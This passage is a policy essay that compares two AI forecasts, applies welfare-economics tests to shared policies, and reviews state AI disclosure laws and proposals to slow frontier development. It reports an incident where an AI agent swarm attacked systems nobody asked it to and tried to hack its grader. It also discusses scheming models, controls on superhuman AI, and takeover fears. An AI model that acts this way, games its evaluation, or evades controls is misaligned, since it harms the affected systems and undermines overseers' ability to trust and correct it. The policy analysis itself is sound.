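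Much of the essay depends on the term "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. The authors agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that the world would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. They disagreed about whether it was likely to arrive that soon.

### The policies and the reasons for them

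Transparency has the firmest support from both sides. Both want developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test systems during and after training, and governments to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. Some American states now require parts of this. Much the same information would address each side's concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor expect social effects that nobody can foresee, so officials need to notice problems quickly. *AI 2027* expects very rapid progress inside a few companies, which outsiders might discover too late without these measures.

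Both sides also want governments to watch for rapid progress that a company keeps secret. *AI 2027* argues that automated research could cause an "intelligence explosion", while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lack of real-world data and other bottlenecks to prevent one. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments will find no explosion, but the monitoring will still produce useful reports of incidents and test results. However, the essay doesn't say what a government should do if it does find an explosion, and the two sides would be most likely to disagree about that.

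Both forecasts justify hiring government staff who can test AI models and follow the industry, but they support different spending priorities. An official who accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would spend more on measuring how people use AI, while one who accepted *AI 2027* would spend more on measuring how much AI research is done by AI.

Both sides agree that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making, but they differ on how long this restriction should last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to keep controlling AI and deciding how to use it. The *AI 2027* team thinks it might make sense to hand over important decisions once developers have rigorously shown that an AI is aligned or under adequate control.

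The essay also calls wider use of AI generally good, partly because people learn about its risks by using it. This partly conflicts with the rule on critical systems, since companies that adopt AI will want it to make decisions. The essay gives only extreme examples of critical systems, so it offers little guidance on a hospital or a power company.

The two sides agree least on the advice to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. For current models, both support alignment research and safeguards that don't depend on it succeeding. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can be controlled without being aligned, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. *AI 2027* accepts this for weaker systems but expects such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor might therefore permit the use of a far more capable system under strict controls, while the other side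 might insist on solving alignment first.

### Unanimity for contradictory reasons

Economists often assume the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone affected prefers one option to another, society should too. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) objected that people can share a preference for conflicting reasons. He called this spurious unanimity and argued that it gives society no reason to share that preference.

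*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%. Suppose each thinks his own chance is 85%. The table shows the duel's value under each man's belief.

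| Belief | Value to first man | Value to second man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man has an 85% chance | 0.1 | −4.1 | −4 |
| Second man has an 85% chance | −4.1 | 0.1 | −4 |

Both men want the duel, but its total value is −4 whoever wins. Gilboa and colleagues argued only that the men's agreement should not be used to justify the duel, not that society should forbid it.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes one remedy, which is to require a single belief that would justify the choice for everybody if everyone held it. The duel fails this test because no single belief can give both people a chance above 5/6 of winning the same fight.

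Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, instead asked whether an action is better under every reasonable belief, meaning each party's belief and any weighted average of them. One version of their test adds up everyone's expected welfare. The total under an average of two beliefs lies between the totals under each, so checking the parties' own beliefs is enough. A still stricter test would require every party to gain under each party's beliefs.

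Their example is a bet between the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson about the filling of a pillow. Stiglitz was 90% sure the filling was natural, and Wilson was 90% sure it was artificial. They had to cut the pillow open to find out. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 of it on a new pillow. Each expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35. Together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on the pillow, so the bet made them jointly worse off under every reasonable belief.

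Brunnermeier and colleagues' test is sometimes inconclusive. Suppose Wilson is instead 90% sure that the pillow is poisonous, and destroying a poisonous pillow is worth $100 to the public. Cutting it open then has an expected value of $85 by Wilson's beliefs, but −$35 by Stiglitz's, which put the chance of poison at 10%. Because one value is positive and the other negative, the bet neither passes nor fails the test.

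We can apply the test to the essay's point about transparency, using invented figures. Suppose reports and audits cost 2 units and are worth 5 if AI is a normal technology and 50 if progress is very fast. Their net value is then 3 or 48, so they pass the test whatever weight a government gives each forecast. They fail the stricter test unless somebody compensates the developers, who bear most of the cost.

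This result depends on what companies have to disclose. Disclosing details like those Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment might help Anthropic's rivals go faster, which would matter most if *AI 2027* is right. The essay mainly proposes disclosing information about capability trends, safeguards, incidents and test results, which is less likely to help rivals than details of how to train a model.

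The advice to treat every system as possibly misaligned passes the test easily if it means restricting what current models can do. For a far more capable model, the two sides would have to decide whether to rely on controls. With the payoffs for open release in the earlier example, using the model is worth 100 − 1000*q*, where *q* is the probability that the controls fail and the model does serious harm. Someone who puts *q* at 1% expects a gain of 90, and someone who puts it at 50% expects a loss of 400. Both would endorse the essay's sentence, but the test doesn't settle whether to use the model, as with the poisonous pillow.

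Unlike the duellists, the forecasters seem to want much the same outcomes. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler found unanimity more convincing when people share either beliefs or tastes. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses a similar principle, which requires society to respect unanimous preferences when people share tastes over the relevant outcomes. If two people value every outcome identically and each expects an action to help, it is also expected to help under any average of their beliefs. A policy on which the forecasters agree should therefore pass Brunnermeier and colleagues' test, if they mean the same policy. Mongin would still object that their reasons conflict. That objection matters if someone cites the agreement as proof that either forecast is right, but it matters less if a government only wants to know whether the policy is worthwhile under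 both.

A government may want an answer even when the test gives none. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025), which opens with experts divided over AI, proposes a way to rank every policy for a planner who wants to help everyone but worries that all the available beliefs may be distorted. Mudekereza proves that, under one natural condition, this planner always adopts a single person's belief rather than a mixture. A different condition allows mixing, but only if people have different tastes and share some beliefs. The forecasters share some beliefs about the next few years, but their tastes may be too similar. A government that used this method to decide about controls on superhuman AI might therefore have to side with one camp.

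### Why leave the reasons unstated?

Courts and legislatures often act without agreeing on reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks they are usually right to do so, and in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) he called the result an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, people may support protecting endangered species out of a duty to nature, a desire for stable ecosystems, or a belief that an obscure species might yield a medicine. They can pass the law without deciding which reason is best.

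Sunstein's example of an official body is the United States Sentencing Commission. Its seven members could not agree on how to rank crimes by severity, and they lacked the evidence to set each sentence by how much crime it prevented, so they based their guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past. An agreement like this saves time and shows respect for people's deepest commitments. The losing side also gives up less, because it loses one decision without having its whole theory rejected.

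The reasons for protecting species can all be true together, but only one of the two forecasts about whether strong AGI will arrive within the next decade can be right. Sunstein's defence therefore supports the forecasters' decision to cooperate more than it supports their conclusions. He conceded that agreement doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and that the Commission may have built past ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines.

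Sunstein was more interested in agreements on particular results, such as who wins a case, than in agreements on general principles, which leave the hard choices to someone else. American legislators, for example, have created agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and letting officials decide what those words mean. Several of the essay's points are closer to agreements on general principles. An auditor would have to decide which tests to run, and a regulator how much autonomy counts as control.

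*Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommended incompletely theorised agreements to two earlier camps in AI policy, one concerned with present harms and the other with advanced AI. It suggested they cooperate on issues such as disinformation and military AI, but warned that such agreements could fail if AI changed quickly, because nobody would have worked out when they stopped applying. The agreements could also end discussion before the camps found a policy both liked better. The worst result would be a vague principle such as "ensure responsible AI development", which settles no policy and hides the disagreement. A certification scheme with named tests would be much more useful.

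The essay partly avoids these dangers. It states where its authors disagree about controls and handing over decisions, and Narayanan and Kapoor have said they are helping to develop indicators that could show which side is right. But it doesn't say which developments would end the agreement, and this omission became a problem within a year.

### Forecasts that both sides shared

All the forecasters expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They thought that in early 2029 people would still do most work and AI would not be able to discover new science independently.

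The forecast about science failed more than two years early. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and an Anthropic model found the core algorithm for another refutation with no human input. The essay did not define "new science", but excluding a major discovery in theoretical computer science would be strange.

The two sides held their shared forecasts for different reasons and with different confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect strong AGI any time soon. The *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely" that it would probably come after 2028, since Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Eli Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore be much more surprised if strong AGI arrived before 2029.

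People can also agree on a probability because each has only part of the evidence. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this problem "complementary ignorance". Suppose two experts start at 10%, and each sees a different clue that triples the odds. Each will then say 25%, but if the clues are independent, someone who knew both would say 50%. Nothing suggests that this caused the essay's mistake, but it is a reason not to treat a shared number as confirmed.

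The *AI 2027* team had been revising its forecasts in both directions. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028, two years earlier than in the joint essay. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. Kokotajlo then brought his median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change.

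Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts sharply, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. They now think AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is close to the essay's definition of strong AGI, so at least some of them have probably abandoned the shared forecast about 2029.

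They calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Averaging it with more cautious forecasts would have given a government an even lower probability. Brunnermeier and colleagues' test has the same limitation. It uses only the parties' beliefs and averages of them, so it protects a government against choosing the wrong side but not against an error that both sides share.

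Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is less affected, because it is about how slowly society changes, and they said in advance that a new breakthrough should not count against it. Their forecast about jobs can't be judged until 2029. But they also wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, and that claim is much harder to defend if METR is right that AI caused most of the recent acceleration.

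Two opposed forecasts don't cover every possible outcome. AI might make major discoveries while companies are slow to adopt it and it still makes mistakes booking flights. A rule against letting AI control critical systems would do little about a dangerous discovery by a model that didn't control any. Reporting requirements would be more useful, if they covered what models discover as well as how companies test those models.

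The new forecasts also changed what one side wants. Lifland and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, now call for an industry-wide pause or a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement. The joint essay proposed none of these. Both sides may still support all six of its policies, but those policies do not include what Lifland and colleagues now consider most urgent.

### Other ways to find common ground

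Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a government position halfway between the two forecasts could be incoherent, because each forecast follows from its own account of how technology changes society. If their own account is wrong, they expect it to be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly. For example, the writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, treats self-improving AI as a central disagreement, while Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss it because they think the real obstacles lie outside the technology. Alexander and his co-authors have also asked Narayanan and Kapoor to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, which the two consider meaningful only for someone who already accepts the other view.

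Their warning applies to beliefs more than to actions. The rescuers in the miners puzzle were right to block neither shaft, even though they knew the miners were all in one shaft or the other. Narayanan and Kapoor value common ground on policy more than agreement about the future, but they expect even the easy policies to be very hard to carry out.

Looking for agreement on broader goals, RAND researchers Predd, Baker and colleagues argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026) that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: a way for people and AI to coexist in which people keep meaningful control over their own affairs, and enough stability between competing powers to make that possible. Fudan University's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026) describes the debate as one between people who insist on rapid progress and people who see AI as a threat to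 human existence. Both sides could accept RAND's goals, but they would still disagree about how fast to build AI, and much of what counts as "meaningful" control would still have to be decided.

A second, more specific RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends that the United States give priority to avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes. It calls for making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter adversaries' military use of AI. The strategy tries neither to win the race to advanced AI nor to slow it down. It doesn't depend on a forecast of when strong AGI will arrive, but Kokotajlo et al., who wrote *AI 2027*, would now consider it inadequate without a slowdown.

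## Disclosure laws and the proposed slowdown

Several American states now require some of the transparency that both groups of forecasters wanted. Some heads of AI companies have supported milder versions of the slowdown that only one group wanted. Both measures respond to a dispute over how dangerous the most advanced AI is, but a slowdown would do far more harm than disclosure if the danger turns out to be exaggerated.

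### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed its first bill on the subject, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and would have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his veto message and a letter to him from members of Congress, who saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause such harm.

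Newsom then asked a group of experts how the state should proceed. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. The experts were unsure whether the most worried forecasters were right, but thought that inaction would be extremely harmful if they were. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the report strongly emphasized transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, took the report as confirmation that lawmakers had to act "with haste" against foreseeable risks, and amended SB 53 to follow its recommendations.

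The experts' argument is a good reason to act, but it would support SB 1047 as well as SB 53. The two bills differ mainly in what would be lost if the worried forecasters are wrong. SB 1047 could have kept a harmless model off the market, while SB 53 requires its developer to write reports. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom called it a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal law.

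### What the three laws require

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. ZwillGen (2025) explains that large developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year, report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and protect whistleblowers. The heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Penalties can reach $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

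New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law also covers developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report critical incidents. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is broadly similar. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits were among the requirements that California lost with the veto.

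The fines are small. A company with just enough revenue to fall under the New York law would be fined at most 0.2% of its annual revenue for a first violation. The laws rely much more on publicity and on making it illegal for a company to break its own published framework.

Disclosure laws may also miss some important models. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train, often far fewer. The threshold also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so some of these models may still exceed it. But as training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models.

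### What a report is worth

A disclosure law makes companies provide, at their own expense, information that other people can use. Such a law can be worth no more than the information it produces.

In the earlier release example, monitored release is worth 90 − 140*p*, where *p* is the probability that the model schemes, and choosing with full knowledge is worth 100(1 − *p*). The difference is

100(1 − *p*) − (90 − 140*p*) = 10 + 40*p*.

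At a 5% chance of scheming, monitored release is worth 83 and choosing with full knowledge is worth 95, so the knowledge is worth 12 units. At 30%, the figures are 48 and 70, so it is worth 22. (The formula applies only where monitored release is the best choice without the knowledge.)

Real reports are worth less than perfect ones because they are sometimes wrong. Suppose an audit raises an alarm for 80% of scheming models and 10% of the others. If *p* is 30%, an alarm raises the probability of scheming to about 77%, and the company should withhold the model. Without an alarm, the probability falls to about 9%, and monitored release is best. The expected value is 53.7 units if the company follows the audit and 48 without it, so the audit adds 5.7 units, compared with 22 for an audit that is always right.

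If *p* is 5%, the same audit is worth almost nothing. An alarm raises the probability only to about 30%, so the company should still choose monitored release. Without an alarm, open release becomes very slightly better. An audit that costs 2 units would therefore be worth doing if *p* is 30% but not if it is 5%, at least if the audit informs only this one decision.

That limits the case for disclosure, and people who say disclosure has no downside overlook this. But a published report can inform decisions by customers, other developers and legislators, even if the company that wrote it learns nothing new. The information is still useful to them only if it could change what somebody does.

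### Do the laws burden companies for little?

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces the missing evidence.

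Lawmakers who demand proof of danger before they require any reports may never get that proof, because companies hold much of the evidence and don't have to share it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened its users, and Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft never published an account of what went wrong. They also quote legal advice that warns engineers about putting possible defects in writing, since a court might later see what they wrote. A company that follows such advice will have less evidence to disclose, even if it later wants to be open.

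Casper and colleagues compare demands for more evidence about AI to those the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used to delay regulation. Such demands can be a tactic, but an honest critic might also make them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the people calling for evidence-based AI policy are a varied group. The people they quote include Narayanan and Kapoor, who have since supported mandatory disclosure in the joint essay. Much of the disagreement disappears once people specify which kind of regulation they mean.

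Casper and colleagues answer the objection that reports are burdensome by arguing that leading developers have already promised to take most of the proposed measures, such as assessing risks. This makes the laws easier to comply with, but it also means they add less. Their main effect on a careful company is to stop it from quietly dropping a promise. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify any significant change to their frameworks, which would have made Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard harder to miss.

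A company can also protect itself by promising very little, because SB 53 largely lets developers decide what goes into their frameworks. Independent audits are a better check on this than self-written reports, but they cost more. Casper and colleagues call the burden of registering a model "practically negligible", which is convincing for a form with a few basic facts but less so for a yearly audit of an entire company.

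Another worry is that reports will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers, which is what evidence is supposed to do. That is a good answer, but a company might still fear that officials will misread an ambiguous result.

### Do they do too little if the danger is real?

SB 53 does not let California stop a release. If a report revealed a dangerous model, the state would have to rely on the company, other laws or a new law.

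Reports may also come too late. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that was assessing them. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the whole internet. A report 72 hours after such an attack would be useful mainly for preventing the next one, and only if there was still time.

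This objection shows that disclosure laws are insufficient, but it is no reason to repeal them, because governments that want to block dangerous training or releases will need to know what companies are doing. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues listed 15 measures that would produce evidence about AI, including incident reports, whistleblower protections and outside risk assessments. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI. The three state laws add several more.

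The disclosure laws hold up, in a modest sense, whichever side is right. If the danger is exaggerated, companies lose some money and staff time. If it is real, the public gets earlier warnings, but somebody else has to act on them.

### The proposals to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI capable of automating AI research might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, because society might need "the option to buy time". Many news organisations mistook this for a demand to slow down, as in ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

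Amodei, who had signed the letter, went further in September and called for a slower pace. He thought the idea had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from models that weak. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believed an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

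In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the period. Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

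Amodei's company, Anthropic, has started doing some of this voluntarily. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it will try a 14-day wait and that it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

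Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the delays these measures would cause. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's research continued during it.

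These model estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that the initial wait would be much shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped for. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Another reason the six-week delay is easier to defend is that Anthropic used it mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment training.

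### A limit on predicting text

On the day Amodei published his plan, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before building smarter systems.

Such limits need a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For *N* tokens it is

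perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln P(*tᵢ* | earlier tokens)).

A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so under the proposed limit, developers would agree not to go below a set perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but saw three drawbacks. One is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses what the model later learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost equal pretraining results but scored 127 and 142.5 on a broad index of ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better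 than o3 but scored 137 on the index, against o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Developers could also get around a limit by making their models worse at predicting text without making them less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text poorly.

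Kaplan's other concern was that companies would respond to the limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. The limit might therefore make models more dangerous while slowing their development. Kaplan would also track models' overall ability, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among models with public parameters, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best models did. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a strict limit would at most halve the pace of progress. It would also give companies a new reason to find other ways to improve their models. Larsen and colleagues still consider a limit worth having alongside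 other measures.

### Why no slowdown is free

If the feared acceleration is harmless or never happens, a slowdown delays new medicines and other benefits, and much of the harm from that delay would fall on future patients. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, doubts that the danger justifies new restrictions. In September, he said the concern was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rather make companies pay for harm through product liability than require them to seek approval, and that he thinks they can slow down on their own if they are worried. Sacks later called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed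 to restrain (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026).

It is reasonable to suspect that a slowdown would protect incumbents. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it. Expensive audits could keep out small competitors, but a law can avoid this by exempting small companies, as the revenue thresholds in California and New York do. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it would hold back the leader more than companies trying to catch up. Whether a slowdown protects incumbents therefore depends on details that Amodei's outline mostly leaves open.

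Liability works less well if the danger is catastrophic, because courts award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

Sacks suggests that worried companies slow down by themselves, but as the employees' letter describes, every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The following example uses invented chances of disaster.

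| Action | Careful company leads | Rival leads | Chance that the rival leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Slow down alone | 5% | 15% | 70% |

If the careful company slows down alone, the overall risk is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 15% = 12%, compared with 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 15% = 11% if it carries on. Slowing down halves the risk if the careful company leads and doesn't change it if the rival leads, but it also cuts the careful company's chance of leading from 80% to 30%. As in the disarmament example, act-state independence fails, so the dominance argument for slowing down doesn't work.

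Slowing down alone would still reduce the risk if the rival's chance of leading stayed below 60%. Companies may also copy one another's precautions, as Amodei hopes they will in a "race to the top". Mowshowitz objects that if a company races to stay ahead so that others will copy its safety practices, it also encourages them to race.

An agreement could avoid most of this problem. If both companies slowed down, and this cut the rival's risk to 7.5% while its chance of leading stayed at 20%, the overall risk would halve to 5.5%. But the agreement has to include everyone who might take the lead, and Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much depends on China. Companies in democratic countries also need government support for some kinds of coordination, which may otherwise be illegal.

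### Preparing to slow down

The employees' request is easier to defend than any of the slowdowns. Suppose slowing down does 10 units of harm if the danger is not real and 40 units of good if it is. If the probability that the danger is real is *p*, slowing down now has an expected value of 40*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 10, so it makes sense only if *p* is above 20%.

Now suppose that building the tools for a slowdown costs 1 unit, and that governments will use them only if clear evidence of danger appears. If the danger is real, the evidence has a 50% chance of appearing in time. Preparing is then worth 0.5 × 40*p* − 1 = 20*p* − 1, which is better than doing nothing if *p* is above 5% and better than slowing down now if *p* is below 30%. Someone who puts *p* at 10% and someone who puts it at 25% should both prefer to prepare, although only the second would expect to gain from an immediate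 slowdown.

The result depends heavily on whether a warning comes in time. If the evidence would arrive in time in only one case out of ten, preparing and waiting is never the best choice, which leaves slowing down now or doing nothing. Someone who expects AI research to speed up very suddenly therefore has good reason to reject "prepare first" as a compromise.

Even that person needs the tools, because a government can't enforce a limit on capability without a way to measure it, or a waiting period without access to the companies. Sacks could still object that a government with the power to slow AI down will be tempted to use it too readily. A law can reduce that risk by stating in advance what evidence would justify a slowdown and when it would end, but people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will struggle to agree on those terms.

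OpenAI and Anthropic have already disclosed figures that outsiders can use to judge the proposed limit, and neither company had to slow down to do so. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in return.
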